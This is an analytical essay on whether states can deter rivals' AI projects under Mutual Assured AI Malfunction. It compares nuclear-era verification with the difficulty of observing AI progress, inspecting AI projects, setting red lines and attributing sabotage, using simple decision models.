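# Can AI capabilities be credibly threatened? Observability, attribution and targetability in AI deterrence

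## What made nuclear threats credible, and what would threats against AI projects need?

Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from some action by threatening to punish it or make it futile. During the Cold War the word came to refer mostly to nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each had enough to destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, which strategists call mutual assured destruction (MAD). Since 2025 some strategists have argued that great powers could restrain one another's work on artificial intelligence in a similar way.

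The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang. They argue that a state racing alone to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, should expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Critics doubt that the nuclear precedent applies to a project whose progress is hard to see from outside, whose failures can look like accidents and whose most valuable product is a computer file.

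### What a threat needs in order to deter

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping the development of smarter-than-human AI, explains deterrence in its critique of MAIM, *Refining MAIM* (2025). In its account, a state that wants to prevent some action announces a red line, the act or condition that will trigger its response, and threatens to harm the other side if it crosses that line. The threat is credible if the other side believes the state has both the capability (the technical means to carry out the threat) and the will (the resolve to do so despite the harm to itself). MIRI uses Taiwan as an example. The implicit red line is a large-scale Chinese attack, and the threat includes American military intervention and severe economic damage, although Washington deliberately leaves its exact response open.

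Threats can deter by denial or by punishment, a distinction that *Deterrence by Denial* (2025), an annotated bibliography from the Royal Australian Navy, dates to 1960. Denial makes the action likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invasion would stall. Punishment threatens harm that would outweigh the gains even if the action succeeded; economic sanctions are the usual peaceful example. Strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate, MIRI reports, but it may not deter at all unless it can nearly guarantee failure.

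Drawing on work such as Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, MIRI arrives at seven conditions for success:

1. The other side cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. Its capability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its will to carry out the threat is credible.
6. The threatened cost exceeds what the other side stands to gain.
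7. The other side responds to costs and benefits at all.

MIRI wrote the list to test MAIM and concluded that MAIM falls short, so the list comes from a critic. But nothing in it is specific to AI, and nuclear weapons are the obvious case to test it on.

### How well could nuclear rivals see each other?

A nuclear explosion in the open air scatters radioactive debris across borders. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union secretly tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan. Five days later an American weather plane carried special filters from Japan to Alaska, and technicians with a Geiger counter found traces of radioactivity on them. Burr (2009) notes that this was the detection system's 112th alert and that natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. The CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), dated 9 September, still listed volcanic activity and gases from the American plant at Hanford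 as possible explanations. More flights, rainwater collected by the Navy and laboratory analysis confirmed that it was a nuclear test, and President Truman announced it on 23 September. The Soviet leadership had not known that such a detection system existed.

The United States could detect a finished Soviet bomb within weeks, but it had misjudged the first one's arrival by almost four years. Three days before Truman announced the Soviet test, CIA analysts still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a first bomb. The agency's clandestine officers had gathered details of East Germany's production of distilled calcium, which is used to make uranium metal, but the analysts failed to consider them.

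Early attempts to count missiles also went badly. In the late 1950s many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). An intelligence estimate of February 1960 projected 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. By August 1960 the agencies conceded, in an estimate that appears in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, that they could not positively identify a single operational launch site apart from the test range. They still made projections for mid-1963, with the Army and Navy favouring 200 launchers, the CIA director 400 and the Air Force 700. The Army's intelligence chief objected that the absence of sightings was itself evidence, and that his colleagues were overestimating because they disregarded it.

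The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961) put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, with the Air Force dissenting at about 50. Censors have removed many of the lines that describe the new evidence, but Gresham, a military writer, credits the CORONA photographic satellites, along with other sources, with making such estimates credible. Analysts also knew what to look for, because launch complexes in the field closely resembled those at the Soviet test ranges. A later estimate in the State Department collection shows that the Soviet Union had deployed its first-generation ICBM on only four launchers, at one complex. Forecasts also improved. In September 1961 the agencies expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and they later judged that 105 to 120 were operational in October 1963.

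In *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a talking paper, the CIA accepted that bad estimates had contributed to belief in a missile gap, but blamed the impression that Soviet advances in rocketry and space flight had made on officials, legislators and the public from 1957. Soviet propaganda encouraged that impression. The countable arsenals of later deterrence theory thus emerged in the 1960s, and counting them depended on launch sites being large, fixed and recognisable from above.

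Warheads were harder to count than launchers because a missile can carry several, hidden under its nose cone. Earlier treaty rules assigned missiles a number of warheads that did not necessarily match the number they carried, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. New START, the American-Russian treaty that entered into force in 2011, was the first to let inspectors count the warheads on a missile directly, according to the association's *New START on the Brink*. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried, and inspectors could then choose a missile at short notice and check its count. The host country could cover the re-entry vehicles, the cones that hold the warheads, as long as inspectors could still tell how many there were. Before the pandemic,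 the two sides made eighteen such visits a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

None of those arrangements still operates. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and stopped exchanging data, the United States responded in kind, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing its central limits, and by December no negotiations on a successor had begun, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

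States are left with "national technical means", the satellites and other intelligence that each gathers for itself. These are good enough that American officials used them to judge that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists in *The Aftermath*. The Federation also estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each side loaded its existing missiles and bombers to the maximum, which would leave far fewer traces than building new silos.

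MAD probably works despite that uncertainty. To be deterred, a government tempted to strike first needs to believe only that enough of the other side's weapons would survive, and whether "enough" means 400 warheads or 800 hardly changes the decision. The victim of a large nuclear attack would also know that a red line had been crossed. Exact counts matter a great deal for treaties and defence budgets, but the retaliatory threat depends on them much less than the usual contrast between countable missiles and invisible AI suggests.

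### What MAIM proposes

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Developers set the weights through a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust them over weeks or months until the model does well on its training material. Compute is the processing power of such chips, and a data centre is the building that houses them with their power supply and cooling. After training, the weights are a file that anyone with access can copy and anyone with enough chips can run. Hendrycks and colleagues regard compute as the most reliable indicator of what a developer can achieve, and cite analyses in which the correlation between a model's compute and its benchmark scores was over 95%.

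*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state has reason to fear a rival's AI project whether or not the rival can control what it builds. If the rival built a superintelligence and lost control of it, every other state would be in danger. If it kept control, it might gain a "strategic monopoly", with inventions that upset the nuclear balance, such as sensors that locate missile submarines or defences that stop a retaliatory strike. Leaders who feared they would soon lose the chance to act have considered preventive attacks before, as the United States did over China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

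"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the most likely route to such a monopoly is an intelligence recursion, in which fully autonomous AI systems do AI research and design their successors. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if research overall went only ten times faster than today, a decade of progress would take a year, and whoever started first might stay ahead indefinitely. A recursion is therefore MAIM's main example of a red line.

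The threatened response is an escalation ladder. It begins with espionage against developers' communications, staff and buildings. Covert sabotage comes next. An insider might tamper with the training data, or hackers might make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints and nobody is sure why. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that feed them, and then physical strikes on the same targets, though Hendrycks and colleagues think the strikes are probably unnecessary. At the highest level, a state attacks many data centres at once or threatens things unrelated to AI. Most of these steps are forms of denial, since they aim to make the project fail, but MIRI observes that the highest level crosses into punishment.

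Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM largely as a description of the world, calling it "the default". They argue that espionage and sabotage are relatively easy and large data centres are exposed, so any state bidding for dominance must already assume that competitors will disable its project. In their view, states need only collectively recognise this situation, without lengthy treaty negotiations. To keep it stable, they suggest that governments explain the escalation ladder to one another, build data centres far from cities and open them to inspection. They also want understandings against fortifying data centres, much as the superpowers preserved their mutual vulnerability by limiting missile defences in 1972.

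Calling MAIM the "default" regime overstates the case. AI projects may well be vulnerable today, but that vulnerability deters a government only if it believes someone will exploit it. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this when they write that MAIM describes the current situation "once MAIM is common knowledge". In April 2025, MIRI asked why, export controls aside, nobody could yet observe threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. A defender of MAIM could plausibly answer that no project had come close enough to provoke them, but then MAIM would be a forecast rather than a description of the current situation.

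### Retaliation and pre-emption

MAD deters an attack by threatening retaliation after it. MAIM threatens to disable an AI project while it is still unfinished and has harmed nobody. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) makes this distinction between retaliation and pre-emption, and compares MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme.

Hendrycks and Khoja reject mutual assured destruction (MAD) as the standard for judging Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Two of their critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, had argued that AI threats lack the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of nuclear ones. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, and that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace the sabotage. They add that MAD has succeeded even though events strained its assumptions, and that MAIM has the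 more modest goal of holding off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a regime they can verify.

They are right about the structure, but it weakens their argument somewhat. A state that plans to retaliate can wait until it is attacked, so it does not need to see inside its rival's laboratories. A state that plans to pre-empt has to judge how close an unfinished project is to completion. US intelligence made that kind of judgment before the Soviet test of 1949, when it forecast mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. That forecast is a more relevant precedent for pre-emption than the filters on a weather plane that detected the test afterwards.

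MIRI's seven conditions still apply to MAIM without the analogy to MAD, because none of them mentions retaliation, surviving a first strike or proof of who carried out the sabotage. A state that only wanted to wreck rival projects, and did not care whether the threat deterred anyone, could do so with just monitoring, capability and will. But Hendrycks and Khoja hold that MAIM deters, which requires the rival to know roughly what would provoke sabotage and to prefer to avoid it.

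The conditions differ in weight between MAD and MAIM. Capability must meet a higher standard under MAIM, because sabotage has to work against one particular project in time, whereas a state with a thousand warheads can still deter if most of them would fail. The effect on will is less clear. A government that pre-empts still has a country to save, which may make its threat more believable than a threat to retaliate after its country has been destroyed, but it also has to strike first, in peacetime, on the basis of intelligence reports. Hendrycks and Khoja loosen the communication condition most, since they deny that a red line must be precise or fixed in advance. The line must still cover every practical route to dominance, or a rival will use one that it leaves open. On responsiveness to costs, Hendrycks and Khoja count rationality among the MAD assumptions that make unhelpful tests, yet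 *Superintelligence Strategy* requires, for both MAIM and MAD, that destabilising capabilities stay in the hands of rational actors.

The threatened loss must also be large enough to deter. Iskander Rehman of RAND, a research organisation, and his colleagues object that a state which halts its own programme loses essentially what it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and might turn to less dangerous methods than a recursion. They also doubt that any government would press on at all costs against rivals who kept escalating. Much depends on how long sabotage can delay a project, because a few weeks' delay is minor compared with the prize that Hendrycks and Khoja describe.

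## Can a state tell when a rival's AI project has crossed the line?

Some evidence about an unfinished AI project is easy to collect. Large data centres are conspicuous, as are their power supplies and cooling equipment, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) counts these centres among the more transparent parts of AI development. Governments can also track purchases of advanced chips.

The same data center can train a new model, run a consumer chatbot or host thousands of AI systems doing research on their successors. The political scientist Sarah Kreps writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that meaningful progress in AI sits in datasets, private code and private computing clusters, so outsiders can't count it the way they count missiles.

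### Four obstacles to watching a rival

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold calls this MAIM's critical vulnerability. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold fears that the United States might see China stockpiling chips, conclude that China was racing ahead and attack what was really a national cloud-computing programme. He also fears that it might miss a new model design and respond too late.

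Arnold's first reason for expecting such errors is that chips, compute and data centres are poor proxies for progress. New algorithms and model architectures, and more efficient learning from data, may matter as much, and satellites cannot photograph them. Arnold's example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models required, and attributed this partly to better algorithms. R1's release shocked financial markets, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

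R1 is good evidence that a developer's hardware can be a misleading guide to its AI capabilities, but it is a mild case. It competed with the best American models but did not surpass them, and foreigners found out about it because DeepSeek published it. The developers of a secret project would not do that. However, a bid for superintelligence might need far more hardware than R1 did, which would make it easier to detect.

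Arnold's second problem is speed. A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before rivals understand what has happened, and each side, knowing this, has a reason to attack early. The third problem is that development is spread out. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some at several sites, with more in allied countries. Monitoring is probably easier for China than for the United States, because security at American companies is lax, while Chinese firms have close ties to a state that places few limits on its own counterintelligence. Leading Chinese firms reduce this advantage somewhat by publishing their models.

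The fourth problem is that spying to monitor a rival's progress looks like spying to steal its technology. An agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to get there. Each side will therefore guard its secrets more tightly, and may spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is. But the prospect of theft could also make a lagging state less likely to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it saw no hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

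### Why developers struggle to see the line too

Perfect espionage would remove many of these difficulties but not all, because developers do not always know what their models can do. MIRI points out that capabilities advance together. A company that tries to build the best programming model will probably also build a better AI researcher, whether or not it intends to. Developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. A model can also improve considerably after its initial training, through further training or software that lets it use tools and work in steps.

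Progress is also gradual. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, the best score has risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year, which leaves no obvious place to set a threshold. MIRI expects AI's help to AI researchers to grow smoothly too, which would let a state advance by "salami slicing", in steps each too small to justify an attack.

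The companies hold the best evidence about that help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, examined the company's February 2026 account of the risks from automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the account relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests. A later Anthropic report, discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, described an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's own researchers, compared with 54.8% and 50.3% for two earlier models. Substituting for researchers is close to the capability that MAIM's red line concerns, and outsiders know about these results because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

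In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about how to measure progress, even with full access to their own models. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed a shared measure drawn from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. At each point the model assigns a probability to the piece of text that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Lower perplexity is better, and a model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

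A week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and backed perplexity as the measure. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

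Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), lists the figures behind the objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a cap on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

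Kaplan also warned that a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a cap would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended AI behaviour. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap would miss. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity still rose about half as fast as the overall trend (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

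Still, perplexity may be better than what foreign governments can watch now. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who prefers it to raw compute, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. But an intelligence service would have to steal the loss figures or trust the ones its rival reports, and the trick Kaplan describes would work as well for a government hiding a project as for a company dodging a voluntary limit. Kaplan would add other measures, including how much AI speeds up AI research. That measure is the closest to an intelligence recursion, but outsiders can see very little of it.

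### Acting on an uncertain alarm

False alarms can outnumber correct ones when real bids for dominance are rare, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 5% of the rival projects that worry a government are real bids, and that its intelligence service raises an alarm for 80% of those and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, the 50 real bids set off 40 alarms and the 950 harmless projects set off 95. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, are correct.

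Whether the government should then strike depends on the stakes. A strike pays only if

p × s × L > C

where p is the probability that the threat is real, s is the share of the loss that a strike would avert, L is the loss from waiting if the threat is real, and C is the cost of striking, including any retaliation. Let C be a fifth of L, so that p × s must exceed 0.2. If a strike would avert the whole loss (s = 1), the product is about 0.3 and the government strikes. If it would avert only half (s = 0.5), the product is about 0.15 and the government holds back. The value of s depends on what there is to hit and how fast the rival can rebuild it.

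With s = 1 the government would act on every alarm, and 95 of its 135 strikes would hit harmless projects. A second alarm with the same error rates would raise p to about 77% only if it were independent of the first, and that would justify a strike even with s = 0.5. Alarms about chip deliveries and new power lines are not independent if both come from the same data centre. If a government thinks the loss from waiting is more than twenty times what it would lose by carrying out a fully effective strike, the original 5% is enough to justify striking without an alarm.

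The rival can anticipate all this. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, analyse large, rapid shifts of power that a state brings about by investing in arms. They prove that peace prevails if the investment decision is perfectly transparent, because the state knows its adversary would attack before the investment paid off, and so does not invest. If the investment can go undetected, the state may be tempted to present its adversary with a fait accompli. The adversary knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

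This result supports the idea behind MAIM, that a threat of pre-emption can keep the peace. It also supports Arnold's criticism, because AI research is about as far from perfectly transparent as a large investment can be. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility endangers any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right, since in Debs and Monteiro's model the danger comes from hidden investment, not doctrine. But this means MAIM makes the race safer only to the extent that it makes projects easier to see, and preparing sabotage does not do that by itself.

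Kreps thinks this uncertainty makes the ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) the most dangerous time. By AGI, she means AI that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields. During that period, states can misjudge one another's capabilities and intentions, as the superpowers did in the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Reaching AGI sooner might therefore be safer, if governments could follow its development. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, disagrees about speed, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety.

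Kreps's argument depends mostly on her assumption that rivals could see benchmark results, the scale of training and other signs of capability. Arnold doubts they could. If they could not, moving faster would shorten the period of uncertainty but also leave less time to correct a mistake.

### Inspection and the secrets it exposes

Governments could try to make AI projects more transparent by agreeing to inspections. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, an idea that builds on their *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They sort technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors need to look closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart, but if the technology is also deeply integrated, a close look reveals much more than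 the inspection requires.

Nuclear energy is easier to inspect because its uses are narrow. International inspectors can visit a power station and learn little about the host's conventional forces. To check an AI model, they would probably need its algorithms, its training data and details of how its owners use it, which would expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect states to prefer competition even when both would gain from restraint. MAIM draws its line between fully autonomous AI research and other uses of AI, rather than between military and civilian uses, but inspectors would face much the same difficulty. Thousands of AI agents improving a company's software may run on the same chips as thousands designing its next model, and inspectors would have to see the work itself to tell them apart.

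*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand transparency, which could lead to inspections. MIRI calls this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line it can't monitor, yet the threat is supposed to make monitoring possible. The state would have to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, which MIRI compares to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that states will not hurry to accept inspections without strong pressure, and that a rival that refuses them and fortifies its projects would confirm its hostile intentions.

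A state could escape this circle by making a refusal to admit inspectors the red line, since a refusal is visible. But if Vaynman and Volpe are right, an innocent state also has good reasons to refuse, so treating refusal as proof of guilt would produce more false alarms like those in the example above.

A more modest form of inspection would track compute. Daley imagines an American-Chinese agreement under which each side declares in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with inventories of chips. Chips might also use cryptography to attest to how they had been used, without revealing the training process. The agreement would provide warning but not limit development, so Daley thinks it plausible only if neither side expects a small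 lead to become a lasting monopoly. That condition is a serious restriction here, because MAIM starts from the fear of such a monopoly. A threshold on training runs would also miss the AI researchers carrying out a recursion if they were copies of an existing model.

Daley's precedent is the 1963 attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the parties needed on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. They settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests. Better instruments would have helped, but each number was a political judgment about how much doubt to accept. Daley expects the same bargaining over AI, and adds that improvements can undercut one another. For example, a better analytical tool lets inspectors detect more violations but also infer more secrets from the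 same records.

Inspectors do not yet have a reliable instrument for examining AI models themselves. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under an earlier missile treaty had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. They did so by measuring the neutrons from the missiles' warheads, and any trained expert could check the reading. Research into the inner workings of AI models has not produced evidence that experts would accept as readily, and Fujimoto and Benz conclude that arms control is unprepared for frontier AI. They see more immediate promise in measures that build confidence through transparency without imposing limits.

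### Moving or blurring the red line

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that imprecise red lines can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Courts also enforce imprecise standards, such as laws that require people to act "reasonably". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, but they think continuing talks could clear up the remaining ambiguity.

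This argument is sound when the uncertainty is about how a state will respond, but weaker when the facts are hidden. Washington would know if the American grid failed, even if it had to work out why. A government watching an AI project might not know whether there was anything to respond to. Blurring the line may make a cautious rival stay well short of it, but it does not reduce the watching state's false alarms.

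David Abecassis has argued that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time. But rivals can use that time only after they notice the recursion. If companies hand over research to AI gradually, as MIRI expects, rivals may still be arguing over whether a recursion has begun while it is under way. MIRI adds that waiting for a recursion before reacting means reacting at the last possible moment.

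MIRI would prefer an earlier line, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments can see both far more easily than they can see algorithms, and an early line leaves time to recover from a mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja are also open to earlier lines, once better transparency makes them enforceable.

This is the most convincing answer to Arnold, because the cluster itself would be the violation and a state would no longer have to guess what it was for. But the rule would also stop medical research and ordinary commercial services that depended on such a cluster, and MIRI acknowledges that it would delay some of AI's benefits. R1 also remains a difficulty, because as developers learn to do more with fewer chips, governments would have to lower a limit that was safe when they set it, and each reduction would catch more harmless projects.

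## Does the threat work if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage?

When an AI project fails, its owners need to know whether somebody attacked it and, if so, who. Attribution covers both questions. A government may be sure it was attacked without knowing who did it.

### Accident or attack?

Within about a week in November 2026, technology failures struck Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. The aviation failure grounded aircraft for hours. Conspiracy theories spread on social media, but Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The Trump administration saw "zero" sign that the failures were linked or that hostile actors had caused them. A cyberattack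 did breach an unclassified CIA system that month.

That week would have given a saboteur good cover. Such weeks may become more common, because AI tools keep finding software flaws and organisations that rush to fix them sometimes break something else. Sabotage would be even easier to hide in a disappointing AI model, because developers who cannot predict a model's abilities have no firm standard for judging whether it was sabotaged.

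Organizations have raised false alarms about cyberattacks, suspected the wrong culprit and failed to notice real attacks. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, describe a false alarm from 2018, when the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be after its voter database. The party's own Michigan branch had hired the hackers as a test. In 1998 the US Defense Department traced intrusions into its networks to Abu Dhabi, suspected Iraq and sent a strike team, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

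### Who needs to know?

Suppose China considers sabotaging an American AI project. The United States can try to deter China by threatening to retaliate, but it must then be able to recognise an attack and identify the attacker. China is also threatening to disable the project if the United States goes too far. It is less obvious that China's threat needs attribution.

Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and operating habits, and that a swarm of autonomous systems might have no identifiable operator. Hendrycks and Khoja deny that this matters to MAIM.

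The threat can discourage a developer even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage, because a company that expects its training run to fail has less reason to pay for it. Wildeford and Delaney also argue that fear of escalation, even to nuclear war, could deter the saboteur. But a saboteur who expects to stay anonymous has less to fear, so anonymity may even strengthen the threat, and their objections about attribution and escalation partly cancel out.

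The reply has a problem because Hendrycks and Khoja want sabotage to communicate as well as disrupt. They propose escalating interventions that show a rival how worried other states are, and say that if talks fail, early escalations can "act as a message that a line has been crossed". Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise suggests that a state reveals its red lines as it escalates.

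Sabotage that nobody notices communicates no threat. Engineers who mistake it for a bug will look for the bug and carry on. If they recognise an attack but can't identify the attacker, they learn that someone objects, but their government doesn't know whom to negotiate with or what would make the attacks stop.

A saboteur could solve this problem by revealing that it was responsible. The commander of US Cyber Command once said the command was looking for "loud" cyber weapons, which a victim could trace to the American military. The saboteur could also admit responsibility privately to the victim's leaders, which might spare them public pressure to retaliate. Either way, it would lose the protection from retaliation that anonymity provides. It could instead announce a general policy of sabotage and deny each act, but then it would invite blame for accidents as well.

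A third state could exploit the confusion. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. If it did, the United States might mistake the attack for a Chinese warning and retaliate against China. American officials say Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. So MAIM can frighten developers even if nobody can identify the attacker, but the orderly escalation that Hendrycks and Khoja hope for requires attribution.

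### When does retaliation deter a saboteur?

An invented example shows how much attribution the victim needs. Retaliation deters a government from sabotage if

q × R > G

where q is the chance that the victim correctly attributes the attack, R is the cost of the retaliation that follows and G is what the government gains from sabotage. Let R be 40 and G be 10. If q is 0.9, the expected cost is 36 and the government holds back. If q is 0.2, the expected cost is 8 and sabotage pays.

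The break-even point is 0.25, far below the standard of proof in a courtroom, if the victim always retaliates once it identifies the right culprit. If it retaliates only half the time, q must exceed 0.5.

The other two numbers, R and G, matter as much as q. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, observes that a state losing the AI race might happily trade its rook for its opponent's queen. Retaliation against its own weaker AI sector would do it little harm, and with R at 8 even certain attribution would not deter it. A government that expects a rival to gain permanent dominance may also put G so high that only the threat of a major war would outweigh it. Better attribution might therefore not deter sabotage in the case that most worries MAIM's proponents.

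The formula also assumes that an innocent state is safe. Baliga and colleagues drop that assumption, and in their model a potential attacker considers how much an attack would raise its chance of suffering retaliation. If f is the chance that the victim would retaliate against it even when nobody had attacked, the condition becomes

(q − f) × R > G

With q at 0.5 and f at 0, sabotage adds 20 to the government's expected loss, so it holds back. If f rises to 0.3, sabotage adds only 8 and becomes worthwhile again. A victim that blames China for its accidents therefore gives China less reason to abstain from sabotage.

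### How better information can weaken deterrence

The model has one potential victim and several potential attackers. After each apparent attack, the victim sees imperfect evidence of who did it. It benefits from punishing the attacker but loses by punishing an innocent party. The attackers have no direct stake in one another's actions, but the victim's suspicion is divided among them. If one becomes more aggressive, the victim suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more as well. "Imperfect attribution makes deterrence multilateral," Wolitzky told MIT News. This is a problem for any account of AI deterrence that considers only the United States and China. The model also predicts that a state able to disguise itself will imitate rivals that attack often and whose attacks are easy to recognise, because the victim suspects them most readily.

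Better information usually helps the victim. In the model, deterrence always gets stronger when the victim has fewer false alarms or detects more attacks whose perpetrators it can identify. But the victim is better off missing an attack completely than detecting it and being unable to identify the attacker confidently enough to retaliate, because ambiguous cases cast doubt on clear ones.

An example with Iran as the victim shows how detection can backfire. Iran's potential attackers are Israel and Saudi Arabia, and it retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure which of them attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the ones it detects all look Israeli. Some Saudi attacks also look Israeli, but every attack that looks Saudi is Saudi. Iran is confident enough to retaliate whichever country an attack appears to come from, although it is only about 76% sure when the attack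 looks Israeli. Israel uses 80% of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia uses half.

Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look like Saudi attacks. Iran can no longer be confident that an attack that looks Saudi came from Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating against such attacks. Saudi Arabia therefore attacks more often, which makes Iran also doubt that attacks that look Israeli came from Israel. Iran ends up never retaliating, and both neighbours attack whenever they can.

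Finding stronger proof can also weaken deterrence. Suppose American analysts discover a feature that appears only in North Korean attacks, but can detect it only some of the time. Retaliation is certain when they find it, but when they don't, its absence makes them doubt that North Korea was responsible. In the model's example, the chance of retaliation after such an attack falls from two thirds to one third, and North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter. Mueller calls the ability to attribute attacks "unequivocally desirable", which is probably right as a rule of thumb but too strong as a general claim.

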